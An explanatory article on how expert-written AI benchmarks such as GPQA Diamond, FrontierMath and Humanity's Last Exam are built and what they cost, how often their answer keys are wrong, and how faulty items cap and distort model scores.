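# What expert-written AI benchmarks cost and how many of their answers are wrong

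## What an expert-written benchmark is and how its answers can be wrong

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Each question's writer also supplies a reference answer. A question and its reference answer make up an item, and all the reference answers together form the answer key. An evaluator gives a model each question, compares its replies with the key and reports the share that match. A score of 60% on a benchmark of 500 items means that the model's replies matched the key on 300 items, whether or not the key was correct.

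Since 2023, specialists working for pay or for prizes have written the hardest benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Before release, the makers usually send a question to one or more validators, experts who answer or review another expert's question. Some faulty items still get through. An item is faulty if its answer key is wrong, if its question has no single right answer, or if the code that checks the replies is wrong. The error rate is the share of items that are faulty, and an audit is a check of the items after release.

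### From a reply to a score

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to mark. In a sample question from *GPQA*, a documentation page for the UK government's model-testing software, Inspect, the model must choose which of four energy gaps is wide enough to tell apart two short-lived quantum states, then reply with the word "ANSWER" and a letter. Evaluators typically extract the letter by pattern matching, compare it with the key, and average the results over all questions, according to *Why benchmarking is hard* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. With four options, blind guessing scores 25% on average. A reply in the wrong format scores nothing, even if the physics is right, and Epoch AI has seen models score below random guessing for that reason.

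Short answers take more judgement to grade, because "0.5", "1/2" and "one half" are the same answer. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used a second AI model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to compare each response with the reference answer. They instructed it to treat the reference answer as "precise and unambiguous", not to attempt the problem itself, and not to argue for any other answer. This is sensible, since a judge that reopened every question would have to be as good as the experts, but it means that grading can't catch a wrong reference answer.

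In mathematics, a program can mark the answers. For the benchmark FrontierMath, the model works with a Python tool and submits a short function that returns its answer, often a whole number and sometimes a symbolic expression. The function may run for up to 30 seconds, and the model gets one point or none, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The makers ask for large numbers or complicated objects as answers, so that a guess has less than a 1% chance of success. In programming benchmarks, the evaluator runs the model's own program against a set of tests.

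Under all of these rules, only the final answer counts, so a model can get the point with bad reasoning or miss it despite good reasoning.

### Why the makers turned to specialists

The older standard test of general knowledge is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). It covers 57 subjects, from law to virology, and students helped to collect its questions from free online sources. Models used to score poorly on it, but the best scored above 90% by the time the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors published *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of Humanity's Last Exam.

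A benchmark is saturated when every leading model answers nearly all of its questions correctly. Only harder questions can then show which model is better. By 2023, those questions had to be close to the limit of what specialists know. The web has a limited supply of such questions, and copying them would have been risky because they and their answers may already have been in a model's training data. Benchmark makers therefore needed experts to write new ones.

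In 2023, David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. New models are usually tested on its hardest part, the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, which *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes as a standard test for frontier systems.

In November 2024, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced *FrontierMath*, a collection of unpublished mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Since its revision in June 2026, it has held 338 problems, ranging from undergraduate level to research mathematics.

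The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in 2025. It has questions in more than a hundred subjects, including mathematics, classics and ecology. About a quarter of its 2,500 public questions are multiple-choice, and the rest call for a short answer. Around 14% include an image.

Some expert-written benchmarks have stayed difficult longer than others. The top score on GPQA Diamond is already 96.3%, according to *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page where Artificial Analysis publishes its own test results.

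### The kinds of fault

The examples below are invented, and much easier than real items, so that the fault is visible without a doctorate.

The simplest kind of error is a wrong answer in the answer key. Suppose the question is how many neutrons a carbon-14 nucleus contains, and the writer enters 6, the number of protons, instead of 8. Models that answer correctly are then marked wrong, while any model that answers 6 gets the point.

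When a question is ambiguous, the answer key is right on only one reading. For example, the answer to "How many bonds does a molecule of ethylene contain?" is five if the double bond between the two carbon atoms counts as one bond, and six if it counts as two. A chemist who always counts a double bond as one may enter "five" without noticing the other reading.

A missing assumption is harder to see, because the wording may be clear. Suppose a question asks "At what age may a customer buy wine in a shop?" and the answer key gives 21. That is correct in the United States but wrong in Britain, where the age is 18. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) found law and accounting questions in MMLU that depend on American rules without mentioning them. They describe unstated context as especially hard to catch. This is presumably because a reviewer who shares the writer's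 assumption has no reason to question it.

Some questions have several valid answers. If a question asks for a prime number between 20 and 30 and the key is 23, a model that correctly answers 29 gets no credit. In multiple-choice tests, Gema and colleagues found options that were synonyms of the official answer. They also found questions with no correct option, and they suggest that someone may have cut five options down to four and removed the right one.

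The code that checks answers can also be wrong. For example, if a problem calls for any multiple of 12, a programmer might reason that 12 is 2 times 6 and write a script that tests whether the answer is divisible by both 2 and 6. That script would wrongly accept 18. A script can also reject correct answers, for instance if it compares them as text and rejects "0.5" because the key has "1/2".

Finally, a correct answer can come with a wrong explanation. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam had to supply a worked solution with each answer. A writer reducing 16/64 to its lowest terms, for example, might strike out the two sixes and get 1/4, which is correct even though the method is invalid.

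A bad explanation does not change a score, because the usual scoring rules use only the question and the final answer. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of Humanity's Last Exam, therefore left out items with this fault when isolating the effect of its corrections on scores. The other faults can all change a score, but they don't always. An ambiguous question does not lower a model's score if the model reads it the way its writer did. On a four-option question with a wrong answer key, a model that guesses at random will still match the key a quarter of the time.

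Faulty items can also raise a model's score. Gema and colleagues compared how models did on faulty and sound MMLU items in the subjects with the most errors. The models mostly did worse on the faulty items, but in professional law and formal logic some did about as well or better. The researchers suspect that these models had memorised the answers in training, because correct reasoning should not reproduce a wrong key. For a solver who has not seen the key, such faults put the ceiling, the score expected of someone who answers every sound item correctly, below 100%.

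An error rate depends on which items the auditors examined and what they counted as a fault, so both should be reported with it. Zhai and colleagues sort the faults in Humanity's Last Exam into 19 kinds: five in the question, four in the answer and ten in the explanation, which has no effect on a score. An auditor who counts every flaw in an explanation can report a much higher rate than one who counts only flaws in questions and answers, without either making a mistake. Under the definition given above, an item with a good answer and a bad explanation is sound.

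Real items do not always fit neatly under one kind of error. Zhai and colleagues corrected a question about speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece of it. The question asks what share of the draft the second model should accept if the two models are identical. The original key was "less than 1", on the grounds that a graphics processor runs slightly different calculations in the two roles and so produces slightly different numbers. The auditors changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value, and recorded a wrong answer. That seems the better key, but one could argue that the original describes what happens on actual hardware, and that the real fault was not specifying theory or practice. In that case the error was a missing assumption, and the question should be corrected instead of the key.

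Zhai and colleagues put other items, which they could not judge right or wrong, in a separate "uncertain" group. Some would have needed assumptions that are not standard in the field, or an authoritative outside source. On others, the experts continued to disagree or the team did not have the right specialist. The error rate from an audit of expert-written questions therefore depends on how the auditor counts the uncertain items.

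### Who can check a hard answer

Anyone with a periodic table can catch the carbon-14 error. But one of the published sample questions from Humanity's Last Exam is about how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Very few people could confirm that answer from memory, and most biologists probably couldn't either.

Looking up the answers does not help much, because the makers chose questions that are hard to answer by searching. On GPQA, highly skilled people from outside a question's field spent more than half an hour on it on average, with unrestricted web access. They got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing, so people like them cannot audit the test. Even a distinguished expert in the same discipline may be unable to check the answers. Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in mathematics, said the research-level FrontierMath problems he looked at were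 outside his area and "looked like things I had no idea how to solve".

Even qualified reviewers need time to check an answer. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. At five hours each, solving all 338 problems once would take 1,690 hours, roughly a working year, and no single mathematician covers all the branches. A reviewer who reads the writer's solution will finish sooner than one who solves the problem from scratch, but is also more likely to repeat the writer's mistakes. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam had many thousands of submissions to get through and were not expected to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. They concentrated on whether the question met the guidelines.

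One checker per question may not be enough. Phan and colleagues report that in several cases one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that settled the matter and that the others had missed. An expert who says an answer is wrong may simply not know what the question's writer knows. Some questions also rest on the writer's own experiments, so there may be no publication to check them against. The benchmark's makers therefore used several reviewers and gave the writer a chance to reply, which takes even more time from experts who are already scarce.

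Hard questions are useful for testing strong models because hardly anyone can answer them, but that also makes their answers hard to verify. As questions get harder, fewer people can check them, each check takes longer, and each hour of checking costs more. A benchmark maker with a fixed budget has to choose between writing more questions and checking the ones already written.

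## 2023: GPQA and the price of having specialists check each other

GPQA stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". A question is Google-proof if a clever outsider with a search engine still can't answer it. When Rein and colleagues released the benchmark in November 2023, they therefore had to show that experts in the field agreed on the answers and that outsiders could not find them. They paid a separate group to test each claim.

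### From draft to finished question

The experts held doctorates in their subjects or were working towards them. One expert wrote a multiple-choice question, marked the right answer and explained why it was right. Another expert from the same field then tried to answer it. The team then allowed one revision, and a second expert answered the revised question. Finally, three skilled people from outside the field tried to answer it, with free use of the web.

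It would be cheaper to have validators just read the answer and approve it. But as Jin, Liu and colleagues explain in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), which introduces their own knowledge benchmark, a reviewer on a flat fee per question loses nothing by approving a doubtful answer, and two such reviewers will tend to approve it together. They call this "lazy consensus". GPQA's validators had to answer the question themselves, which makes laziness easier to spot. A validator who picks an option at random will disagree with the key three quarters of the time.

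David Rein, GPQA's first author, later described the project's costs and weak points in *Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?*, a post on a New York University (NYU) website. He says pay averaged nearly $100 an hour but doesn't give separate rates for writers, validators and outsiders. Jin and colleagues put the average at about $95 and describe the scheme as heavy on bonuses. Rein explains the purpose of only the outsiders' bonuses. They earned large bonuses for answering correctly, because an outsider who gives up after two minutes makes a question look harder than it is. The outsiders spent over 35 minutes on each question on average, which Rein attributes partly to the bonuses and partly to their own interest.

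Jin and colleagues calculate how large a bonus must be in a different scheme, where two reviewers assess the same item and the better review wins a bonus if it also meets a minimum standard. A reviewer gains by being careful if the bonus is larger than the extra cost of careful work divided by the extra chance of winning. For example, if a careful review takes $30 worth of extra effort and raises the chance of winning by at least 40 percentage points, the bonus must exceed $30 / 0.4, or $75. Jin and colleagues also recheck a random 5 to 10% of approved items and penalise both reviewers if one is flawed. They think GPQA's bonuses reduced the risk of lazy consensus but didn't formally rule it out. That's fair, although their own guarantee also rests on assumptions, chiefly that more effort produces better reviews and that the people awarding the bonus can tell which review is better.

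### What $120,000 bought

GPQA cost about $120,000, not counting Rein's salary. The costs below are based on Rein's rough breakdown of the time spent on each question, at $100 an hour.

| Step | Time per question | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 30 minutes | $50 |
| Two expert checks | 2 × 15 minutes | $50 |
| Three outsiders' attempts | 3 × 20 minutes | $100 |
| Total | 2 hours | $200 |

On these figures, half of the money went to showing that the questions were hard and a quarter to showing that the answers were right. Without the outsiders, their $100 could have paid for four more expert checks per question, for a total of six. But then nobody would have known whether the questions were Google-proof, and a test that anyone can pass with a search engine is a poor measure of expertise.

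Rein warns that the real times were a bit different. The largest difference is in the outsiders' attempts, which he budgets at 20 minutes each but which took over 35 on average. Three attempts with 15 extra minutes each would have added 45 minutes per question, which costs $75 at the same hourly rate.

At $200 each, $120,000 would pay for 600 questions. GPQA's main set has 448, so the average cost is about $268 per question. Some of the difference comes from questions the team collected but left out, and some probably from work that took longer than Rein's round numbers. If the whole budget is divided among the 198 Diamond questions, they cost about $606 each.

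That is three times the price of taking one question through the procedure. Researchers can still use the other 250 questions in the main set. But anyone who wants a set like Diamond also has to pay for writing and checking the questions that get rejected, because they can't tell which ones will qualify until the experts and outsiders have answered them.

### What expert agreement measures

The team had no higher authority to consult, so it used the experts' answers to each other's questions as evidence of whether the answer key was correct. Expert agreement, the share of questions on which a validator's answer matches the writer's, was 65% across all submitted questions, before any filtering.

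Rein and his colleagues then read the responses of the validators who had disagreed with the writer. In a quarter of these cases, the validator stated or described their own mistake. Out of every 100 validator answers, 65 matched the writer's and 35 didn't. Adding a quarter of those 35, or nearly 9, to the 65 gives the 74% that papers about GPQA often quote.

So 26 answers in 100 still conflict with the key after the team discounted the mistakes that validators described. Some of these questions may still be sound, because two experts in the same subfield may know quite different things, as Rein points out, and a validator who gets a good question wrong doesn't always realise it. Rein therefore treats the disagreements as an upper estimate, with up to 35% of the questions containing mistakes on the raw figure and up to 26% on the adjusted one.

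Raw agreement of 65% is consistent with very different error rates. Suppose there are 100 questions. If all are sound but the validators know enough to answer only 65, the error rate is zero. If the validators answer every sound question correctly and never match a faulty key, 35 questions are faulty. If they instead guess on the faulty questions, 47 could be faulty, because they would match about 12 of those keys by luck and answer the other 53 questions correctly. Even Rein's upper estimate is therefore not a strict limit.

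Expert agreement is still useful. If it is low, the makers know that something is wrong with the questions, the validators or both, and they can look for the problem in the individual disagreements. Rein then uses the agreement rate to estimate the benchmark's ceiling.

### Choosing the Diamond questions

A question could get into Diamond only if both expert validators had chosen the writer's answer, or if one had chosen it and the other had made a clear, demonstrable mistake. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, at least two of the three outsiders also had to get it wrong.

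Later papers often shorten the first condition to "both experts answered correctly". That leaves out validators who answered differently and then admitted a mistake, usually after seeing the writer's solution. If lazy consensus got into GPQA, it most likely did so here, because a validator who isn't sure who is right can settle the disagreement by conceding.

Rein concludes that probably between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions are sound. A question can satisfy the rule and still be flawed. A validator can pick the writer's option for a different reason, or for a wrong one. The writer and validator may have learned the same misconception. A question may contain an obvious misprint that any specialist would silently correct. Two people guessing independently among four options have a 1 in 16 chance of both choosing the keyed answer.

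That range is wide because it is unknown how often an expert matches the key of a faulty question. To show the effect, the table gives a rough calculation of the share of sound questions among those on which both validators matched the key. The calculation assumes that 74% of all submitted questions were sound, that a validator matched the key 65% of the time overall, and that the two validators worked independently. It leaves out the admitted slips and the outsiders' answers.

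| Chance of matching the key of a faulty question | Chance of matching the key of a sound question | Sound questions among those both matched |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 79% | 97% |
| 50% | 70% | 85% |
| 65% | 65% | 74% |

In the first row, experts can only guess at a faulty question, so two matches with the key are strong evidence that the question is sound. In the last row, they match faulty keys as often as sound ones, so their agreement is no evidence of soundness, and Diamond has the same share of faulty questions as the larger set it was drawn from. Rein guesses that false matches are rare, which would put Diamond near the first row, but he says this is an intuition that isn't based on any measurement.

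He can think of only one way to measure it, which is to have the writers and validators discuss each question together and see whether they had understood it the same way. If three people spent 15 minutes on each of the 198 questions, that would take about 150 person-hours and cost roughly $15,000 at GPQA's rates, an eighth of the original budget. Most of the difficulty would be in getting the same people back.

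The selection also makes Diamond a poor test of human experts. Artificial Analysis says PhD experts reach 65% on it, but according to Rein that figure is for the full collection before filtering. For Diamond itself, Inspect lists a human expert baseline of 69.7%, while labindex, an online index of benchmarks, lists 81.3%. The two figures can't both describe the same people answering the same questions. Any figure from the original validators would overstate their accuracy, because the team kept a question only if at least one of them had answered it correctly. A fair comparison with a model needs experts who had no part in the selection.

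### The quantum-channel question

Rein wrote his post because people on Twitter had found a mistake in a GPQA physics question and wondered whether they could trust the rest. He replied that there were surely many more mistakes, and published the validators' comments on the question.

The question is about a quantum channel, a process that changes one quantum state into another, such as noise acting on a qubit (the basic unit of a quantum computer). Physicists describe a channel by a set of matrices called Kraus operators, which must satisfy a completeness condition so that the probabilities add up to 1. The question uses a depolarizing channel, which scrambles the state by an amount that depends on a number p.

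The first validator admitted to "a careless mistake" and evidently accepted the writer's answer after seeing it. This validator liked the question a lot and thought the answer could have been found by elimination, by checking which options satisfied completeness and another mathematical condition. The second validator noticed that the question wrongly attributed Kraus operators to a state instead of a channel, proposed new wording for two sentences, and cited a textbook on quantum information.

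Neither sentence changed. Questions were revised only once, after the first expert check, so the procedure had no step for fixing the flaw the second validator found. Another revision would also have needed someone to check it. At Rein's rates, one more 15-minute expert check on all 448 main questions would take 112 hours and cost about $11,200, plus the writers' time.

Rein reports a second flaw, in the coefficient of the first Kraus operator. The question has the square root of 1 − 3p/4, and he says it should be the square root of 3/4 − 3p/4. His correction looks doubtful. When p is zero there is no noise, so the channel should leave the state unchanged and the coefficient should be 1. The printed formula gives 1, while Rein's gives about 0.87. The printed formula is a standard one for a channel that replaces the state with a completely random one with probability p. Physicists also define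 p in another way, so the question may well be inconsistent elsewhere, but Rein's formula can't be correct under the usual meaning of p.

A physicist who contacted Rein after the release said that the official answer was still recognisable as the right one, because of completeness and the mathematical form a channel must take. So the question is badly worded, but a specialist can apparently answer it. An editor would send it back, though an auditor might let it stand because a solver who sees past the wording can still get the credited answer. Rein counts it among the mistakes and also uses it to show that experts can agree on the answer to a flawed question.

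### Later checks of Diamond

The most thorough published check of Diamond was a by-product of *FindTheFlaws* (2025). Recchia, Mangat and colleagues wanted hard questions with both correct and subtly wrong solutions, to test how well AI models spot errors in an argument. They hired 20 experts, 17 of them with PhDs in a relevant field, to go through all 198 Diamond questions.

For each question, OpenAI's GPT-4 drafted a step-by-step solution from the writer's explanation, and an expert judged whether the solution had problems. If the expert felt unqualified to judge it, the researchers passed the question to someone else. They marked seven questions, or 3.5% of Diamond, as unreliable because their experts disagreed with the question writers.

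For 143 of the other 191 questions, the experts were confident that the solution had no problems. They revised or rewrote the solution for 45 more, but this is weak evidence of errors in GPQA itself, since GPT-4 may have introduced them. For the last three, they were sure that GPT-4 had added no mistakes but would not vouch for the original solution.

The true number of wrong answers could be lower or higher than seven. A disagreement between two experts doesn't prove that the key is wrong, so some of the seven may be sound. But the experts saw GPT-4's version of the writer's reasoning, so they may have repeated its mistakes and missed some errors. Recchia and colleagues also accepted corrections of typos or unclear wording in seven cases. Counting these as faults would bring the total to up to 14 questions, or 7%.

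For several of the seven unreliable questions, one of GPQA's original validators had expressed doubt about the answer. Those doubts were in the project's own files, but the Diamond rule considered only which option a validator had chosen and whether they had made a clear mistake. A validator who chose the writer's option despite doubts counted as agreeing. Rereading the validators' comments on all 198 questions would have been a cheap extra check, probably the cheapest available.

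Researchers can also look for wrong answer keys without consulting experts. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method from educational testing, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker, in this case an AI model, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. If weak models' answers are spread across the options while strong models tend to agree on an answer other than the official one, the official answer is suspect.

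The researchers applied the method to 19,164 items from several benchmarks. It flagged 874 of them (4.6%), including six of the 165 from Diamond (3.6%). Diamond appears to have a slightly lower error rate, though with so few items the difference could easily be chance. Nobody has shown that the six keys are wrong. The researchers did not judge them, because the subject matter was too specialised for non-experts. They also note that GPQA's wrong options are meant to be tempting, so a strong model with partial knowledge may choose one even when the key is correct.

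According to labindex, Epoch AI has a higher estimate, that about 8% of Diamond, or some 16 questions, may be invalid and at least 90% is valid. This second-hand estimate deserves less weight than the check by Recchia and colleagues, but it is close to the 7% from the broader count of their results.

These figures put the share of sound Diamond questions between 92% and 97%, in the upper part of Rein's range, and support his guess that two experts seldom agree on a faulty question. There is still no check in which new specialists answer every Diamond question without seeing the key or a solution, then discuss any disagreements with the question writers. Such a check would matter more now than in 2023, because Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* describes GPQA as "clearly saturated", and a few wrong answer keys can decide the ranking of models that get nearly everything else right.

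### More money and the shortage of experts

A larger budget might have avoided most of these faults. Rein thinks cost is a big constraint. Fifteen minutes is not long for an expert to work through a graduate-level problem in someone else's speciality. If each of the two expert checks took two hours instead of fifteen minutes, a question would need five and a half hours of paid time instead of two, and the 448 main questions would cost about $246,000. Rein says it is easy to imagine costs in the high six or even seven figures. A million dollars would pay for about 22 hours on each question.

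But $100 an hour may not attract the people with the deepest knowledge of a subject, who mostly have good jobs already and aren't looking for extra income. A higher rate would presumably attract some, but in Rein's experience a project that wants these experts has to rely on their wish to contribute to testing AI.

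## 2024: How wrong answers limit what a score can show

Rein replies in his NYU post to the critics who had found the faulty quantum-channel question. He says that even a benchmark with a large share of mistakes can be very useful, as long as its makers can estimate that share.

Rein uses the example of the full, unfiltered set of GPQA questions, up to 26% of which may contain mistakes. If a model improves from 40% to 60% on that set, it has probably become better at science, because most of the questions are sound. If it scores above 74%, at least some of its points must come from questions whose answers the experts dispute. Rein therefore uses the expert agreement rate as an estimate of the ceiling and may stop comparing models beyond it. In his view, the mistakes don't make scores below that ceiling less useful.

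Rein thinks this is worth accepting. Benchmark makers who scrape questions from the internet or generate them with models can often get experts to agree on more of the answers. But those questions may not measure what the makers set out to measure, which he considers a worse problem than a known share of mistakes.

His argument assumes that models learn to answer the sound questions before they learn to give the "correct" answer to the faulty ones. This is mostly reasonable for a test like GPQA, because knowing more chemistry helps a model answer a sound chemistry question but doesn't help it match a wrong answer key. But some faults reward a solver that knows nothing. Kang (2025), in *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, reports that an agent that does nothing outperforms OpenAI's o3-mini on TAU-bench, a test for AI agents. Low scores are also unreliable on a benchmark with that kind of fault.

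### A formula for the score

Let *e* be the error rate, *a* the model's accuracy on the sound items, and *b* the share of faulty items on which its answer matches the key. The score is then a weighted average:

score = (1 − e) · a + e · b

A model that answers every sound item correctly has *a* = 1, which gives the ceiling:

ceiling = (1 − e) + e · b

The value of *b* depends on the kind of fault. If the key is wrong and the right answer is among the other options, a solver who knows the subject never matches the key, so *b* is 0. If no option is right, the solver has to guess and matches the key about a quarter of the time. If two options are defensible, *b* may be near 50%. If the only fault is a misprint that doesn't mislead any specialist, *b* is close to 100% and the fault has almost no effect on the score. A real benchmark has a mixture of these faults, and Rein gives no estimate of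 *b* for GPQA. The table shows how much the value of *b* matters.

| Error rate | Ceiling if b = 0 | Ceiling if b = 25% | Ceiling if b = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 96.5% | 97.4% | 98.3% |
| 6% | 94.0% | 95.5% | 97.0% |
| 8% | 92.0% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| 26% | 74.0% | 80.5% | 87.0% |

The first three rows cover the range of published estimates for GPQA Diamond, and the last row uses Rein's upper estimate for the unfiltered questions. His ceiling of 74% assumes that *b* is zero, which is rather strict for a four-option test. A model that guessed randomly on the faulty questions could score up to 80.5%.

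The formula also shows what happens to the gap between two models, A and B:

score of A − score of B = (1 − e) · (a of A − a of B) + e · (b of A − b of B)

If both models match the faulty keys equally often, the last term is zero and the gap is multiplied by 1 − *e*. With an error rate of 6%, a 5-point lead on the sound items appears as 4.7 points, a loss of less than one question on Diamond. With an error rate of 26%, a 10-point lead appears as 7.4 points. The better model stays ahead in both cases, so the algebra supports Rein when *b* is equal for both models.

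### A worked example with 198 questions

An error rate of 6%, near the middle of the published estimates, means that about 12 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond are faulty and 186 are sound. If a model answers every sound question correctly and matches the answer key on a quarter of the faulty ones, it scores 189 on average, or 95.5%.

A score's room for improvement is therefore its distance from 95.5%, not from 100%, so a model at 95% has half a point left to gain. On 1 September 2026, the best model in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* results had 95.45%, which is exactly 189 questions. This score matches the calculated ceiling partly by coincidence, because the 6% is only an estimate. The next two models had 95.20% and 94.70%, or 188.5 and 187.5 questions (the halves presumably come from averaging several runs), so one and a half questions separated the top three. Vals AI no longer runs the test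 on new models.

A model that scores 92% gets 182 questions right and 16 wrong. Of those 16 misses, 9 are on the 12 faulty questions and 7 are on sound ones. So about 56% of its misses come from faulty questions, and its accuracy on the sound ones is 96.3%. In general, the share of misses due to faulty questions is *e* · (1 − *b*) divided by 1 − score, which here is 0.045 / 0.08.

Anyone who reads this model's wrong answers to learn about its weaknesses will spend more than half of the time on faulty questions. These questions also make progress near the top of the scale look smaller than it is. If a later model scores 94%, total misses fall from 8% to 6%, a drop of a quarter. But both models lose 4.5 points to faulty questions, so misses on sound questions fall from 3.5 points to 1.5, a drop of more than half.

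With the same assumptions, the effect is much weaker lower down:

| Score | Accuracy on sound items | Share of misses due to faulty items |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.6% | 9% |
| 70% | 72.9% | 15% |
| 85% | 88.8% | 30% |
| 92% | 96.3% | 56% |
| 95% | 99.5% | 90% |

These numbers illustrate Rein's point. A model that scores 50% would have scored less than 2 points higher on a test without faults, so there was little reason to worry about the faults when models scored at that level. But the same 12 questions account for nearly all the questions missed by a model that scores 95%.

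Real benchmarks show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked samples from 15 older, easier benchmarks, most of them tests of arithmetic, logic or reading. Scores on such tests often stop rising around 90 to 95%, and developers tend to blame the remaining misses on bad questions and move on. For most of the 15, bad questions did account for more than half of the models' misses.

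The other misses were real, though, and some were surprising. One question describes someone who stirs coffee with a pen, a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and asks what got full of ink. Most of the models said the pen. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the earlier one more than 85% of the time. A score of 95% alone would not have revealed these failures. So losing the top of a benchmark's score range matters a good deal when judging whether a model is reliable, but less when comparing two mediocre models.

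### The sampling error of the same score

Even a benchmark without mistakes gives an uncertain score, because it contains only a limited number of questions. A different set of 198 questions from the same experts would have suited the model slightly better or worse. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary supply and gives the standard error of a score *s* on *n* right-or-wrong questions as:

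standard error = √( s · (1 − s) / n )

For a score of 92% on 198 questions, the standard error is the square root of 0.92 × 0.08 / 198, or about 1.9 points. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors in each direction, runs from about 88.2% to 95.8% and includes the ceiling of 95.5%. A model that scores 92% could therefore be capable of answering nearly all questions of this kind correctly, but have scored lower because of an unlucky set of questions.

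Epoch AI's measured standard errors for eight leading models on Diamond range from 2.0 to 3.2 points. Some are slightly lower than the formula's. For Grok 4, which scored 87%, the formula gives 2.4 points and Epoch AI gives 2.0. This is probably because Epoch AI asked each question several times. Miller explains that repetition averages out the randomness in a model's replies but can't remove the luck in which questions the makers chose.

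Two models that answered the same questions can be compared more precisely, because only the questions on which they differ affect the gap. Suppose only model A is right on 9 questions and only model B is right on 5. A leads by 4 questions, or 2 points, but the standard error of that lead is about 1.9 points, so it could easily be chance. Faulty questions add to the noise. If both models guess independently on the 12 faulty questions, they will differ on four or five of them, about a third of the 14 differences in this example.

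Epoch AI used its standard errors to test whether developers exaggerate their own GPQA results. The largest difference between a developer's score and Epoch's was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick, and no difference was statistically significant. That is reassuring, but the test is lenient because both scores come from the same 198 questions. Luck in the choice of questions affects both alike, so it shouldn't count towards the uncertainty in their difference.

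Adding questions reduces sampling error but not the effect of faulty questions. With ten times as many questions, the standard error for a score of 92% would fall from 1.9 points to 0.6, but the ceiling would stay at 95.5% if the new questions had the same error rate.

### Scores above the ceiling

Artificial Analysis's top GPQA Diamond score, 96.3%, is less than a point above the ceiling in the worked example. Chance is enough to explain the excess, because the ceiling is an average. A model that answers every sound question correctly and guesses on the 12 faulty ones has about a 16% chance of matching the answer key on 5 or more of them, which would give it a score of 96.5% or higher.

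Vendrow and colleagues checked 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and found that 27 of them, or 9%, were badly written or had a wrong answer key. Leading models score about 95% on the benchmark. At that error rate, even if they got every sound question right, they would have to match the key on at least 44% of the faulty questions to reach that score. The questions ask for a number and aren't multiple choice, so blind guesses would hardly ever match the key.

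The excess is even larger for some programming tests. OpenAI reviewed the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, in which a model adds a feature to existing software and tests check the result. Its automatic review flagged 200 tasks as broken, and its human reviewers identified 249. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks. If 249 are broken, a model that solved every sound task would have to pass 42% of the broken ones to get that score. If only 200 are broken, it would have to pass 28% of them.

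One explanation is that models predict the writers' mistakes. For example, a GSM8K problem starts with ten stalls of 20 cows each but later divides 40 new cows among "the twenty stalls". If "ten" is the mistake, each stall ends up with 22 cows; if "twenty" is the mistake, each ends up with 24. The question has no single right answer, but a model with a good sense of how people write such problems may choose the reading used in the answer key. Rein considers this a useful skill, since understanding other people's mistakes matters in many kinds of work. Differences between models that score above the ceiling would then reflect this skill rather than knowledge of physics.

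Another possible explanation is that the model has seen the answer key, since GSM8K and GPQA are public and their answers can get into training data. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tested models on new problems written to match GSM8K in difficulty and form. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Models with larger drops tended to be more likely to reproduce GSM8K's questions word for word, which suggests that they had partly memorised them. Many of the leading models showed little or no drop, so memorisation is a weaker explanation of the excess for those models, although this kind of test does not look at the faulty questions separately.

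The auditors may also have overestimated the error rate. If only 3.5% of Diamond is faulty, the ceiling rises to 97.4% and a score of 96.3% is below it. Apart from luck, this seems the most likely explanation for Diamond, because the estimates are so uncertain and the score exceeds the original ceiling by so little. The two counts for SWE-Bench Pro differ by 49 tasks, so at least one is wrong. A task with tests that are too lax can also favour the models, by passing programs that don't work. Kang reports that 31% of Sakana AI's programs for graphics chips that the benchmark KernelBench graded as correct were wrong. When tests are too lax, *b* is high because the faulty items are easier than the sound ones, and the ceiling is little help in judging a score.

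New questions can help to separate these explanations. A model that has memorised the answer key should lose its advantage on them, but a model that is good at guessing what writers meant should keep it if the new writers make similar mistakes. If the estimated error rate was too high, a second group of experts should find that many of the items marked as faulty are sound.

### When rankings survive the errors

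People often defend a flawed benchmark by saying that every model faces the same mistakes, so the ranking is still right. The formula supports this argument if all models have the same *b*. The best-known evidence for it comes from image recognition. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found wrong or doubtful labels on about 6% of the 50,000 test images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They ranked 34 models with and without these errors in the test set, and the order hardly changed.

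But when Northcutt and colleagues looked only at the mislabelled images that people could correct, the order nearly reversed. Of the 34 models, NASNet, a large one, ranked first on the original wrong labels and 29th on the corrected ones. The small ResNet-18 went from last to first. The larger models had evidently learned the labellers' habits, including their mistakes. This made little difference on the full ImageNet test, because the corrected images were only about 3% of it. They calculated that if that share rose to around 9%, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

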